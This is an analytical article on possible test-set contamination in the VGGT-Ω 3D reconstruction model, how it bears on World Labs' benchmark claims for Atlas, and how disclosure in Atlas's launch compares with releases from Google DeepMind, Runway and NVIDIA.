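On 18 August 2026, the developers of VGGT-Ω publicly warned that benchmark contamination might have inflated the model's results. Fourteen days later, World Labs published the reconstruction test for its Atlas launch, with VGGT-Ω as one of the five baselines, and did not mention the warning. The omission is a lapse in disclosure, but it does little harm to Atlas's result, because an inflated score makes a baseline harder to beat. The bigger problem is that nobody outside World Labs can tell whether it trained Atlas on the test scenes.

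### How contamination survives later training

Meta AI and the University of Oxford's Visual Geometry Group released VGGT-Ω in May 2026 as the successor to VGGT. The new model predicts cameras and depth maps in a single pass, whereas traditional software repeatedly adjusts the cameras and 3D points until they agree.

Wang and colleagues built VGGT-Ω largely to find out how much reconstruction improves with scale. They combined about 30 public datasets with internal ones and footage from a collection of roughly 40 million videos, which gave them about 4 million annotated scenes. Test material can easily go unnoticed in that much data. Two datasets may contain the same room under different names, or a video may show a building that also appears in a benchmark.

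Contamination can affect a finished model even if the last round of training was clean. Developers often train in stages, and each stage starts from the checkpoint that the previous one produced. VGGT-Ω went through 160,000 training steps on annotated scenes, 50,000 on unannotated videos and a final 30,000 on annotated scenes. For each stage,

w_new = w_old + Δw

where w_old is the set of weights at the start and Δw is the total change during the stage. Anything the ancestor checkpoint learned about a test scene is in w_old. It stays in the descendant unless Δw happens to cancel it, and training on other scenes gives the model no particular reason to forget that one.

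The video stage opened a second route for contamination. The team started two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, from the same checkpoint and trained the student to match the teacher's predictions. If those predictions reflected what the teacher had learned from a test scene, the student could learn some of it too, even from videos of other places. The team also froze the parts of the network that output cameras and depth, so the video stage did not change them.

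Wang and colleagues describe a case in which early training data had a lasting effect on a model, although the problem was bad data, not test data. In ScanNet++, a collection of scanned interiors, the depth recorded for the back of a chair is sometimes that of the wall or floor behind it. The team dropped such datasets from the later phase of training, but the finished model is still sometimes unstable in offices with many monitors. They attribute this to noisy data such as ScanNet++ in the early phase.

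They also found that VGGT-Ω had learned to treat people as part of the ground in certain scenes. Averaging some of its weights with the matching weights of the original VGGT removed the error, but averaging a different group of weights did not. This suggests that a model can store what it memorised in fairly specific places.

A developer who finds test scenes in an early training stage therefore can't fix the problem by removing them from the last stage. The reliable remedy is to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the contamination. That is expensive for a model like VGGT-Ω, which was trained on 128 H100 chips.

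### The warning and the retrained model

The AI news site Implicator, which criticised World Labs over this baseline, quoted the August notice. In it, the developers warned that VGGT-Ω's results "may be inflated" and told users not to rely on them during the investigation.

Three weeks later, on 8 September, the developers released the training code and a replacement checkpoint, according to Facebook Research's *vggt-omega* (2026), the model's code repository on Meta's research account. The new checkpoint came from an additional training run, meant to test reproducibility and to address "a potential concern with the original checkpoint". The developers want researchers to use it as the reference for future comparisons on the benchmarks in their paper.

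Facebook Research still recommends the original model, VGGT-Omega-1B-512 from May, for "in-the-wild applications", but adds "no benchmarking". For benchmarks, it offers the new VGGT-Omega-1B-416-Reproduction. This division makes sense because a model trained on the test scenes can still be good at reconstructing a user's own kitchen, even though its test scores are unreliable.

The third checkpoint in the repository, also from May, links 3D scenes to text and has no such restriction. Wang and colleagues describe making such a model by briefly fine-tuning a finished VGGT-Ω at a twentieth of the main training's peak learning rate. If the text version was made from the original 512 checkpoint, it probably has the same problem.

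The repository's main page doesn't identify the affected benchmarks or the stage at which test material may have entered training. It refers readers to a separate document, reproduction.md, for retraining details. On 10 September the developers added lists of the training sequences they used from eight datasets. Outsiders can compare these lists with the scenes in a benchmark, which is the most direct check available. But the paper names about 30 public datasets and describes the internal ones only in general terms.

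Wang and colleagues revised their paper on 27 October and noted that they had updated the camera results. The table compares earlier and revised scores for the 1-billion-parameter version. Lower depth errors (in thousandths) and higher camera-pose scores are better.

| Measure | Dataset | Earlier score | October score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth error | 7-Scenes | 58 | 60 |
| Depth error | NRGBD | 10 | 11 |
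| Depth error | ETH3D | 12 | 12 |
| Camera-pose score | 7-Scenes | 29.6 | 27.4 |
| Camera-pose score | NRGBD | 89.7 | 90.1 |

The October figures presumably come from the retrained checkpoint. If so, contamination did not inflate the original scores by much on these datasets, and some of the difference may have other causes. The new checkpoint works on images with about a third fewer pixels, and two training runs rarely give identical results. The new run may also have improved the model in other ways, which would hide part of the loss from removing the test material.

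VGGT-Ω remains a strong baseline after the revision. Its 1-billion-parameter version still estimates camera poses better than every rival in the paper on all three of these datasets. Its depth error on NRGBD is now slightly higher than Depth Anything 3's, at 11 against 10.

The scores for the 10-billion-parameter version on these datasets did not change. The paper doesn't explain whether the team retrained that version, found it unaffected or simply kept the old results. The larger version's published errors on NRGBD and ETH3D are about level with Atlas's, so if it was contaminated too, those scores are weaker evidence that it could match Atlas.

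### What an inflated baseline does to Atlas's lead

Suppose that a and v are the errors Atlas and VGGT-Ω would have on scenes neither has seen, and that contamination lowers their measured errors by i_A and i_V. The gap that World Labs measured is then

(v − i_V) − (a − i_A) = (v − a) + (i_A − i_V)

If Atlas is uncontaminated, i_A is zero, and contamination in VGGT-Ω would make Atlas's measured lead smaller than its real one. Implicator was right to draw attention to the notice, but the notice is no reason to think World Labs exaggerated its win over VGGT-Ω.

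The October scores give a rough idea of the size of the effect. VGGT-Ω's depth error rose by 2 thousandths on 7-Scenes and 1 thousandth on NRGBD, and didn't change on ETH3D. Adding the same amounts to World Labs' measurements would raise VGGT-Ω's average error over the seven datasets from 36.4 to 36.9 and Atlas's lead from 30.6% to 31.4%. These estimates are only illustrative, because World Labs used a different test protocol and the paper has no scores for the other four datasets.

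Those four include KITTI and ScanNet, where Atlas's lead over VGGT-Ω is largest. VGGT-Ω was trained on the ScanNet series and on Virtual KITTI, which contains computer-made copies of several KITTI driving scenes. Training on related data evidently didn't give VGGT-Ω low errors on either dataset, so its lack of camera poses remains the more likely reason for the gaps.

Removing VGGT-Ω from World Labs' chart would not change Atlas's 12% lead over Pi3X.

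The notice could change a ranking only on Tanks and Temples, the one dataset where VGGT-Ω beat Atlas, and any correction there would favour Atlas. If a clean VGGT-Ω had an error about 5.5% higher, it would lose its lead, and Atlas and Pi3X would share the lowest error. A shift of that size is plausible, since the revised depth error on 7-Scenes is about 3% higher than the earlier one. But the VGGT-Ω paper does not include Tanks and Temples among its benchmarks, so no before-and-after comparison has been published.

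The argument about direction assumes that seeing test material improves a model's score, but a model can also learn the errors in the reference measurements. Suppose VGGT-Ω had trained on 7-Scenes with misaligned depth images and learned to put the edges of chairs in the wrong place. A tester who used the same misaligned depth would score it too high, but one who had corrected the alignment would penalise it. With the corrected depth, contamination would make Atlas's lead look larger than it should. This is a narrow case, and there is no sign that it happened, but nobody can rule it out unless World Labs publishes its test data and scripts.

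Judging by its revised scores, the retrained VGGT-Ω does not appear to be mediocre, so it seems unfair to complain that its high reputation made beating it sound more impressive than it was.

### What World Labs left out

World Labs doesn't say in its launch post which VGGT-Ω checkpoint it ran. The repository offers three. The retrained one came out a week after the Atlas launch, and one of the two from May is the text version. Unless World Labs had private access to another model, it almost certainly used the original 512 checkpoint, which Facebook Research now advises against using for benchmarks.

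The silence may have an innocent explanation. VGGT-Ω had been available since May, so World Labs could have finished its tests before 18 August. Wang and colleagues' official download page for the model had no warning on 6 August. A team preparing a launch might not have rechecked the repository of a model it had already tested.

World Labs also had little to gain from hiding the problem. Without VGGT-Ω in the chart, Atlas would have had the lowest or joint lowest error on all seven datasets instead of six. A footnote saying that the developers thought VGGT-Ω's scores might be inflated would also have made Atlas look better. This makes an oversight more likely than deliberate concealment.

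It was still a failure of disclosure. A company that re-runs baselines for a fair comparison should also check whether the models' developers have issued a warning. Readers of an in-house benchmark can't make this check themselves unless the company identifies exactly which models it tested. Here, an outsider has to infer the checkpoint from release dates.

World Labs could correct the comparison with little work or computing power. Facebook Research measured the original checkpoint's peak memory use at 6.7 gigabytes for 10 images and 7.8 gigabytes for 25, which a good gaming graphics card can handle. The retrained checkpoint has the same number of parameters and uses smaller images, so it should need no more memory. Because the test scripts are already written, World Labs would only have to download the new checkpoint, run it on the seven datasets and replace one set of bars in the chart.

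There is no sign that World Labs has done so. Its index lists four later posts up to 12 November, and none of their titles mentions VGGT-Ω, a correction or new benchmark results. A small edit to the launch post would not appear in the index, but a company that had rerun a benchmark would normally want readers to know.

### Whether Atlas trained on the test scenes

The equation for the measured gap also shows that World Labs' chart would overstate Atlas's advantage over a rival if contamination lowered Atlas's error more than the rival's. Outsiders cannot estimate i_A without a list of Atlas's training data.

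World Labs could have trained on the seven datasets. Anyone can obtain them, and the newest, NRGBD, dates from 2022. A company collecting many images with depth and camera poses would naturally consider datasets like these. World Labs may well have set the test scenes aside, but it doesn't say so in the launch post.

In-house testers will find this problem hard to avoid on some benchmarks. ETH3D publishes laser scans for 13 scenes and withholds the scans for others so that developers can't train on the answers. A company that calculates its own scores has to use scenes with public scans, which it or any of its rivals could have used for training.

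How much a model gains from contamination depends on what it was trained on. Photographs alone would make a scene familiar but wouldn't provide the distance to the walls. Photographs with depth maps and camera poses would train the model on almost exactly what the test measures. The model could also have been trained on a different recording of the same room, which a search for duplicate files would miss.

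Contamination in two datasets, ETH3D and NRGBD, could account for most of Atlas's lead over Pi3X. Atlas's error on each is about half of Pi3X's. If Atlas's true errors there were the same as Pi3X's, its average would rise from 25.3 to 27.6, and its lead would shrink from 12% to just under 4%.

That pattern has a good innocent explanation. Both datasets have unusually accurate reference distances, so a better model's advantage should show most clearly there. Atlas's depth errors of 9.3 and 6.5 on these datasets are also believable, because Atlas is given the camera poses and the revised 1-billion-parameter VGGT-Ω has errors of 12 and 11 without them.

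Test scenes can influence a model even if they never enter its training data. If World Labs used these seven datasets to decide which checkpoint of Atlas to keep, the chosen checkpoint's scores would be slightly too good. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally accurate, but their measured ETH3D errors vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 thousandth. The best-scoring checkpoint will, on average, appear about 1.5 thousandths better than it is. That wouldn't erase a gap of 9.4 thousandths on ETH3D, but it is as large as Atlas's lead over Pi3X on 7-Scenes.

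Atlas may also have benefited from familiar locations in its demonstrations. World Labs showed it flying over Stanford's Main Quad using only ground-level photographs. People have often photographed the Quad, including from the air, and Atlas may have seen some of those pictures in training. A customer with photos of an ordinary warehouse may get worse results. Repeating the demonstration with a building that has never appeared online would be more informative.

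Some language model developers already publish how they check for contamination. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on Nvidia models, describes a procedure that compares the problem statement in each training sample with every benchmark question and shortlists likely matches. A language model then judges each shortlisted pair, separating copies, paraphrases and leaked answers or methods from texts that are only similar in style. The team removed samples with severe contamination, which the language model found in about 3% of the shortlisted pairs. They also tested the procedure on contamination they had deliberately created, and combined it with a method that probes a trained model for traces of a benchmark.

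World Labs could do something similar with images. Software could shortlist training pictures that resemble the benchmark photographs, and a second check could decide whether they show the same place. Computer-made copies of real scenes, such as those in Virtual KITTI, would need a separate rule. World Labs could publish the method and the number of matches for each of the seven datasets without naming the sources of its training data. If it found that Atlas had trained on some of the scenes, it could report the scores with and without them.

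## How other world-model releases compare

Atlas's launch was fairly typical of closed world-model releases, in which the developer does not release the trained weights. Google DeepMind and Runway also announced their latest world models without weights, parameter counts, lists of training data or prices. World Labs published more test results than most of these closed releases included, but it wrote less about its model's limits than Google did, and less about its methods than Runway did in the same week. Open releases disclose much more. NVIDIA published a paper, code and weights for its Cosmos 3 models, although it seems to have held back much of the training data.

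### The releases

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a world in real time as the user moves through it. DeepMind announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025 (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) and Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, eight weeks after Atlas (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026).

Runway, best known for AI video, presented three separate models in *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), for explorable worlds, talking characters and robots. Its Solaris model generates the screen of an app or website frame by frame as the user clicks and drags. *Introducing Solaris* (2026) is dated 31 August, the day before the Atlas launch, and Runway's *Our Research* lists a separate post about the model on 1 September.

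Cosmos 3, from June 2026, is a family of models for developers of robots and self-driving vehicles. Marble is World Labs' own earlier product.

| At launch | Atlas | Genie 3 | Genie 4 | GWM-1 | Solaris | Cosmos 3 | Marble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of release | Early access | Research preview | Research preview | Early access | Early access | Open models | General release |
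| Paper | No | No | No | No | Research post | Yes | No |
| Model card | No | No | No | No | No | Documentation in the repository | No |
| Weights | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Code | No | No | No | Robotics interface only | No | Yes | Viewer only |
| Parameter count | No | No | No | No | No | 16 and 64 billion | No |
| Training data | One phrase | No | No | No | No | Six synthetic datasets | No |
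| Price | No | No | No | No | No | Free download | Free plan, then $20 to $95 a month |
| Access | By application | Small invited group | Trusted testers | By application | By application | Anyone | Anyone |
| Named partners | No | No | No | No | No | Six cloud companies | No |
| Stated limits | A few remarks | Five | Six | None | Four | Section in the repository | A few remarks |
| Scored tests against rivals | Two, partly described | None | None | None | One, described more fully | Several, with a released benchmark | None |
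| Outside result cited | None | None | None | None | None | Leaderboard rankings | None |

"No" means the item is absent from the developer's launch material. Google and Runway have edited the Genie 4 and GWM-1 pages since launch, so those two columns may differ slightly from the original versions.

### Access, partners and price

A missing price matters much less for a research preview than for a product. A preview lets a developer show early work and collect feedback, and there may be nothing to buy yet. Customers who can sign up and pay for a product need to know its price.

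None of the closed previews had a price on launch day. Google gave Genie 3 to what Parker-Holder and Fruchter called "a small cohort of academics and creators". *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Genie 4 went to select trusted testers. Runway put up application forms for GWM-1 and Solaris, and said it was working with "key partners" on a public launch of Solaris. Neither company named its early users. World Labs also used a form and did not name its "select partners", so the missing price and names in September were normal for a closed preview.

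World Labs opened Marble to everyone on 12 November 2025. World Labs did not include prices in its announcement, but Particle.news' *World Labs Launches Marble, a Public World Model* listed a free plan and three paid ones at $20, $35 and $95 a month. Atlas's general release a year later was similar, in that registered users could see the charges more easily than outsiders could.

Atlas customers waited 72 days between the announcement and the general release, while Genie 4 customers waited only 22. Google opened Genie 4 on 18 November to eligible subscribers of Google AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Genie 3 took 177 days to reach AI Ultra subscribers, and then only adults in the United States.

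Those subscribers also got less than Google had announced. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) capped each session at 60 seconds, whereas the August announcement had promised a few minutes. *Project Genie* also lacked "promptable events", typed instructions that change the weather or add a character while the user explores. But the release post listed both gaps.

Google called Project Genie an "experimental research prototype". Four days after it opened, Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford group that works on the authenticity of digital records, wrote that Genie 3 was now a product. Both descriptions are defensible, because people had to buy a subscription to use Genie, but the subscription also covered much else. A developer can call a release a "preview" for as long as it likes, so whether the public pays for the release is a better guide to how much the developer should disclose.

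World Labs also let testers use a preview of RTFM, its earlier real-time model, on the day it announced the model. Offering that access was probably fairly cheap, because RTFM runs on a single chip.

### Papers and technical detail

Among the closed releases, only Solaris came with anything resembling a paper. Runway's research post has 21 named authors and a summary in the style of an abstract. Google thanked dozens of contributors by name for both Genie models but published no technical report with either. World Labs credited its post to the "World Labs Team", so outside researchers have no named author to contact.

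Google used to disclose more. In 2024, DeepMind researchers published a full paper on the first Genie, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on about 30,000 hours of platform-game video. They did not release the weights, but they included a small version of the experiment that could run on a single mid-range chip in under a week. Researchers at Oxford then wrote an open-source implementation, called Jafar, so that other groups could test the method without Google's help. Outsiders can therefore check a method even when the model stays private, provided the paper describes a version small enough to rebuild.

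In the Atlas launch post, World Labs named the model family, the diffusion variant and the types of data, but did not explain how camera poses enter the network. Google disclosed less than this for Genie 3 and Genie 4.

Two days after the Atlas launch, Runway disclosed that kind of detail for another model with camera control. *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes camera input as a stream of movements and rotations, one set per frame. A diagram shows that the network processes each frame as video, audio, text and camera tokens (units of data). It also shows which tokens each part of the network can use when generating the next frame.

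An outsider can use this diagram to predict where GWM Worlds 2 will fail. The model always has access to the opening text description and the first image, but it keeps other past frames only in a sliding window, dropping the oldest as new ones arrive. If a user walks past a red door that was in neither the first image nor the description, turns away, and looks back after the frames showing the door have been dropped, the model has no direct record of it and may well draw a blue door or a wall instead. A tester could look away for 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds to see when the door begins to change. Runway lists imperfect long-term memory among the model's limits, which is consistent with this design.

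A similar test would still measure how well Atlas remembers a room, but the tester could not predict the result because World Labs has not explained which earlier frames Atlas keeps when its context fills up.

Runway also explained how it made Solaris fast enough to use. It taught an existing video model to generate frames in order, reduced the denoising from dozens of steps to a few, and then trained the fast model on its own outputs. The last stage addresses a common problem in which a model trained only on perfect earlier frames can go wrong when it builds on its own slightly flawed ones, with each mistake making the next more likely.

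*SolarWM*, an open-data project from September 2026, uses a related recipe. It adapts a video model, trains it to generate frames in order, and then distils it. Its models were trained on clips of only 5 seconds but can run for minutes or hours. Researchers can compare the two recipes to check, for instance, whether the stage of training on a model's own outputs is what keeps long sessions stable. They can't include Atlas in such a comparison while World Labs says only that it "can" use distillation.

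### Weights, code and parameter counts

NVIDIA's release shows that outsiders can do much more with an open model. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes models that handle language, images, video, audio and robot actions, and lists source code, pre-trained checkpoints and benchmarks among NVIDIA's releases. According to gmagazine's *NVIDIA Releases Cosmos 3*, the smaller model, Nano, has 16 billion parameters and the larger, Super, has 64 billion.

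Even these two parameter counts let a robotics firm estimate its hardware costs before it downloads anything. At two bytes per parameter, Nano's weights take up 32 gigabytes and Super's take up 128. One 80-gigabyte H100 can hold Nano's weights, but Super's need at least two, not counting the memory for the video.

The architecture also affects estimates of training compute. gmagazine describes two "towers", with a backbone of 8 billion parameters in Nano and 32 billion in Super. If each piece of data passes through only one tower, the usual approximation of 6 · N · D operations should use N = 32 billion for Super. Using the full 64 billion would double the estimate. Nobody can make even this rough calculation for Atlas, Genie, Solaris or any other closed model in the table, so Atlas was typical here.

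World Labs has itself used open weights to check another developer's results. For its 3D reconstruction test, it ran five open models on its own computers. Its scores for VGGT-Ω on two datasets were within about a thousandth of those Meta and Oxford had published, even though the protocols differed. This outside check was possible only because the developers had released the weights. When they later found a possible problem and posted a new checkpoint, anyone could repeat the comparison with it.

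Some outside tests, such as judging which output looks better or follows an instruction more closely, require only ordinary access to a model, not its weights. World Labs' raters judged videos from five rival generators that the company could use without inspecting their internals. Runway likewise tested Solaris against a language model from Anthropic.

On launch day, therefore, World Labs could examine ten rival models, five with open weights and five video generators, while their developers had no general way to examine Atlas. The same imbalance existed for Solaris and both Genie models. It usually disappears once a model opens to the public, although terms of service may restrict what competitors can do with the model.

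Hosted access has one lasting disadvantage compared with downloadable weights, because the developer can change a hosted model without telling anyone. If a hosted model's results differ between June and December, a tester may be unable to tell whether the model or the test caused the difference. A tester who downloads a Cosmos 3 checkpoint can run the same file both times.

Announcements can also change after publication. Runway's GWM-1 page still carries its December 2025 date but now also advertises later products. Company blogs rarely keep a dated record of each change, as code repositories normally do. Preprint sites keep earlier versions of a paper, which is how readers could see which VGGT-Ω scores changed in October.

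Some closed releases include code that is easy to mistake for disclosure of the model itself. Runway offered a software kit for GWM-1's robotics model that only lets programmers send requests to Runway's servers. World Labs has published the source code of Spark, which displays Marble's finished 3D scenes in a browser. Both tools are useful to customers, but neither contains the world model or shows how it works.

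A world model can have public weights and still be unavailable to many people. Starling Lab described HunyuanWorld, a family of world models from the Chinese company Tencent, as open source but usable only on a computer with professional-grade components. Tencent's licence for the first version, released in July 2025, also excluded users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

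Reports disagree about Cosmos 3's licence. DataNorth's *NVIDIA Launches Cosmos 3* lists NVIDIA's own Open Model License, while gmagazine correctly lists OpenMDW-1.1, a licence from the Linux Foundation. With an open release, readers can settle such a question by checking the licence file.

### Training data

NVIDIA's disclosure is weakest on training data. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* calls Cosmos 3 the "first fully open omnimodel for physical AI", and DataNorth reports that all the datasets used to train it are public. But gmagazine counts six synthetic datasets, and the closing list of releases in *Cosmos 3* contains no training data. In a post for developers, NVIDIA says it is releasing "datasets" but does not say that these are all the data the models were trained on.

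The narrower reading is more likely, because six synthetic datasets could hardly supply all the language, photographs, video and sound that a model like this needs. Cosmos 3 is an open release, but it probably leaves out some of its training data, as most closed releases do.

A partial list of training data can show that a model was trained on a test scene, but it can't rule this out. If a tester finds a particular warehouse in one of the six datasets listed for Cosmos 3, they know to leave it out of the test. If the warehouse is in none of the six, Cosmos 3 may still have been trained on it through other material. The partial list for VGGT-Ω has the same problem. With either model, a tester would do better to photograph a new place.

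Google and Runway disclosed even less for their closed models. Google did not describe the data behind Genie 3 or Genie 4 in its announcements. For GWM Worlds 2, Runway published one labeled example from its dataset, a clip of a street sweeper giving a woman directions. The labels cover the setting, the two characters, physical rules such as gravity, and a timeline of who moves or speaks when. The example shows how Runway labels its video, but not where the video comes from or whether Runway had permission to use it.

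World Labs' single phrase about Atlas's training data is therefore ordinary for a closed release. The gap matters more for Atlas, however, because World Labs reported 3D benchmark scores on seven public datasets, and contaminated training data could have inflated them. Google reported no benchmark scores for either Genie model.

### Known limits and safety

World Labs disclosed clearly less about its model's limitations than Google did. Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed five limitations for Google's Genie 3. The model allowed only a narrow range of actions, struggled to handle several independent characters, could not reproduce real places exactly, often garbled text, and ran for only a few minutes.

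Google DeepMind lists six limitations for *Genie 4*. Four are nearly word for word the same as for Genie 3. Google has removed the one about limited actions and added two, about drifting details and inaccurate sound. Comparing the lists gives a rough record of what Google thinks it improved in almost 15 months. A reader of the highlights might miss that Genie 4 supports "around a minute" of continuous interaction, less than the few minutes Google announced for Genie 3. Google may have given up session length for realism and sound, though it doesn't explain the change.

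Disclosed limitations are most useful when they specify the conditions under which problems occur. Google warns that objects in Genie 4 may shift when a session runs long or when the user makes several complicated edits or moves around the scene. Runway warns that very quick camera rotations can damage textures and shapes in GWM Worlds 2, so a filmmaker can slow the camera down, and a tester can measure how quickly the picture degrades as the rotation speeds up. Google's statement that Genie 4 can't simulate real places "with perfect accuracy" is less useful, because the errors could range from a misplaced tree to a missing street.

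None of these companies gave failure rates, but customers can learn considerably more from their lists than from the scattered remarks in the Atlas post. Other launches were no better than Atlas at disclosing limitations. Runway disclosed none for GWM-1. World Labs mentioned them only in passing in the Marble post, while promoting a tool for expanding scenes. It said that some parts of a scene could break down into visual errors and that the far corner of a room might be less sharp than the middle.

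The difference between photographed and invented content is especially important for models that start from pictures of real places. Starling Lab compared Genie 3 with SHARP, Apple's model, which turns one photograph into a 3D scene. SHARP stays within the bounds of the original picture, whereas Genie 3 continues past the edge and invents spaces the camera never saw. Atlas can do both. The two kinds of output can look alike, but a journalist checking a photograph would need to treat them very differently.

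Google DeepMind also says that it ran internal safety evaluations before the Genie 4 preview, and that all video and audio from the model carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that helps identify AI-generated content. Google published no results from the evaluations, so readers can't check them. The watermark is more useful to outsiders, because it can help someone with the right detection tool recognise a Genie clip.

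World Labs mentioned neither safety evaluations nor a watermark in the Atlas post. Runway didn't mention either in its announcements of GWM-1 and Solaris, although it did warn that a convincing wrong answer from Solaris could be worse than no answer. World Labs disclosed less about safety than Google did, and roughly as much as Runway.

### How the developers tested their own models

Every developer in the table chose how to present its own model, but some measured more than others. Google published no scores for Genie 3, but compared it with GameNGen, Genie 2 and Veo on features such as resolution, control and response time. All three are Google models, so the comparison shows the company's own progress but not how Genie 3 compares with competitors' models. Google also had SIMA, its agent for virtual worlds, pursue goals in scenes generated by Genie 3, but gave no success rates.

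Google published demonstration clips for Genie 4, included the full text prompt for many of them, and disclosed that it had shortened the recordings. A subscriber can now enter the same prompts and see whether the results are as good as the ones Google selected. One bad result would prove little, but 20 attempts at the same prompt would give a fair idea of how selective Google had to be. World Labs has released none of the prompts it gave to rival video models.

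Runway launched GWM-1 as "state-of-the-art" without any test results. It supplied some evidence 11 weeks later in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026), which compared how eight robot-control programs performed in the robotics version of GWM-1 and in the real world. This test is demanding because a simulated robot grasping a cup is useful evidence only if the real robot tends to succeed too. World Labs published no such comparison for Atlas's robotics demonstrations.

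But eight programs is a small sample. If the simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.98. A reader can tell from the number of programs alone that the simulation could be an excellent guide to which program works best, or only a moderate one.

Runway's evidence for GWM Worlds 2 is thinner still. An AI agent steered a simulated robot to a red flag, to a blue flag, and then to one after the other, and succeeded each time. Runway calls this a simple test scenario and sensibly doesn't base a larger claim on it. An agent with a true success rate of only 37% would still succeed in all three attempts about 5% of the time.

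The Solaris study, which Runway published a day earlier, is the closest match to World Labs' test with human raters. Participants saw how Solaris and a webpage coded by Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's language model, responded to the same request from the same starting image. Runway reports 250 participants, 30 examples and nearly 7,500 judgements, and gives the exact wording of the two questions it asked. When asked which result better followed the instruction, participants chose Solaris 61% of the time and the coded page 24%, and rated the two equal 13% of the time. When asked which behaved more naturally, they chose Solaris 71% of the time and the coded page 21%, and rated the two equal 6% of the time.

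Runway reported ties, so readers can exclude them from these results and calculate win rates. Solaris won 72% of the remaining choices on following instructions and 77% on natural behaviour. Readers can't calculate comparable rates for Atlas because World Labs didn't report ties.

The numbers also allow a more realistic margin of error. Since 250 times 30 is 7,500, almost every participant must have judged almost every example. If these were 7,500 independent votes, the 61% would have a margin of about 1.1 percentage points. But votes on the same pair tend to agree. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between them,

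effective votes = 7,500 / (1 + 249 · 0.3) ≈ 99

and the margin grows to almost 10 points. Solaris still wins comfortably, but the study is much less precise than 7,500 votes suggest. Runway would have learned more by showing 300 examples to 25 people each.

The full breakdown also lets readers see that the three percentages add up to only 98 for each question. Ordinary rounding can't account for the two missing points, but some participants may have skipped questions. The gap doesn't change who won.

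Runway's test has some of the same weaknesses as World Labs'. The company picked the examples, the questions and the single rival. The setup also favored Solaris, which could use the starting image directly as its first frame, whereas Claude had to rebuild the image in code before animating it. One example was a camera pan from a lighthouse balcony down to the waves, which suits a video model far better than a webpage. Runway also didn't publish all the outputs or explain how it recruited the participants. But it disclosed the sample size, the questions and the ties, three of the most important things World Labs left out.

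For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA combined its own tests with outside rankings. It released its HUE benchmark, so other developers can run it on their own models. gmagazine also notes leading results for Cosmos 3 from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester whose image and video rankings come from people choosing between two unlabelled outputs. RoboArena, where evaluators at several universities compare control programs on real robots, ranked a Cosmos 3 model first in mid-2026. Readers can follow the good advice in eWeek's *Nvidia Cosmos 3 Brings Open Weights to Robotics*, which is to treat NVIDIA's claims as the company's own unless they can verify them through the linked leaderboards or independent evaluations.

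A ranking can still mislead developers if the ranked model differs from the one they download. The Cosmos 3 models that Artificial Analysis ranked had received extra training for the tasks being ranked, so a general checkpoint may not match their quality. Rankings also go out of date quickly, and a model that is "first among open models" may still be worse than closed ones.

World Labs could have used a public test for camera control too. WorldScore, a 2025 benchmark that Fei-Fei Li co-authored at Stanford, estimates how the camera moved in a generated video and compares that with the intended path. Its test data and code are public. With WorldScore, World Labs would not have had to design its own test, though Atlas would still have had the advantage of receiving exact camera poses.

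World Labs disclosed more about its in-house testing than Google did for either Genie model or Runway did for GWM-1. It tested 3D reconstruction on seven named public datasets and reported a score for each, and no other closed launch in the table included a comparable test. It disclosed less about its test with human raters than Runway did for Solaris.

World Labs claimed to have beaten ten named competitors, and a developer that makes such a claim should give readers enough detail to judge it. Google published no scores and didn't claim in its Genie announcements to have beaten named competitors. The amount of criticism World Labs attracts may still seem unfair, and if every published number brings complaints about missing details, companies may decide to publish only attractive clips. But World Labs could have provided much of the needed detail in a few extra lines under its chart.

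## How outsiders can test Atlas now

Anyone who signs up for Atlas can now test its camera control and 3D reconstruction, but nobody appears to have published measurements yet. Searches of news coverage and preprints on 6 December 2026 found no independent test or replication, though they did not cover leaderboards, where Atlas may have an entry. Testers can measure camera control with software instead of raters, and can remove most of the doubt about contamination by photographing new places. One legal obstacle is that World Labs' January terms of service restrict benchmarking.

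The public reaction so far consists of impressions. 爱范儿 observed in its trial that Viewfinder has to guess what the back of a sofa looks like when it starts from one photo of a living room. It also quoted Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, an investor in World Labs, who called Atlas the biggest step in 3D generation and reconstruction since generative AI took off. A customer can't learn from either the trial or the praise how far the camera strays from its path.

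The early-access partners had ten more weeks to run tests, but they may not be free to publish the results. Under the January terms, World Labs treats as confidential any feedback customers give on unreleased products and any information they receive about those products.

### What the terms allow

World Labs forbids customers from using its services to "engage in competitive analysis or benchmarking". The clause appears under the heading "Competitive Restrictions", so "competitive" may apply to benchmarking as well as analysis. In that case, a university group could run a benchmark but a rival developer could not. If "competitive" applies only to analysis, any benchmark would break the terms. World Labs' *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) doesn't settle the question because it has no clause on benchmarking.

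These terms predate Atlas, and World Labs may have changed them since, so testers should read the version they see at sign-up. They could also ask for written permission, ideally without giving the company any say over the results. Without permission, they risk losing access during testing, although World Labs can close any account at any time. A 2016 US law, the Consumer Review Fairness Act, voids standard contract terms that stop individual customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments. But World Labs' clause restricts how people use the service, not what they publish, and the law may not help a company or a university.

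A tester who wants to release the test videos with the results should use a paid account, because paying users own their outputs and may publish them. World Labs keeps the rights to whatever free users generate and licenses it to them only for personal, non-commercial use. Developers also may not store what the API returns for longer than its documentation allows, which could prevent a tester from keeping a permanent archive for others to check.

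### Whether the public model is the one from September

It is unclear whether the model that World Labs opened in November is the checkpoint behind the September results. By 5 November the company had at least one other version, the fast variant in Frameboy, which it also built into Viewfinder as a live view on top of a scene. A tester checking the September claims should use the ordinary rendered frames rather than the live view.

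Repeating the September tests would give some indication of whether Atlas has changed. If its average error on the seven 3D datasets is again near 25.3 thousandths, the model has probably not changed much. A very different score would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a change in the model or from a difference in the test protocol, which World Labs only partly described.

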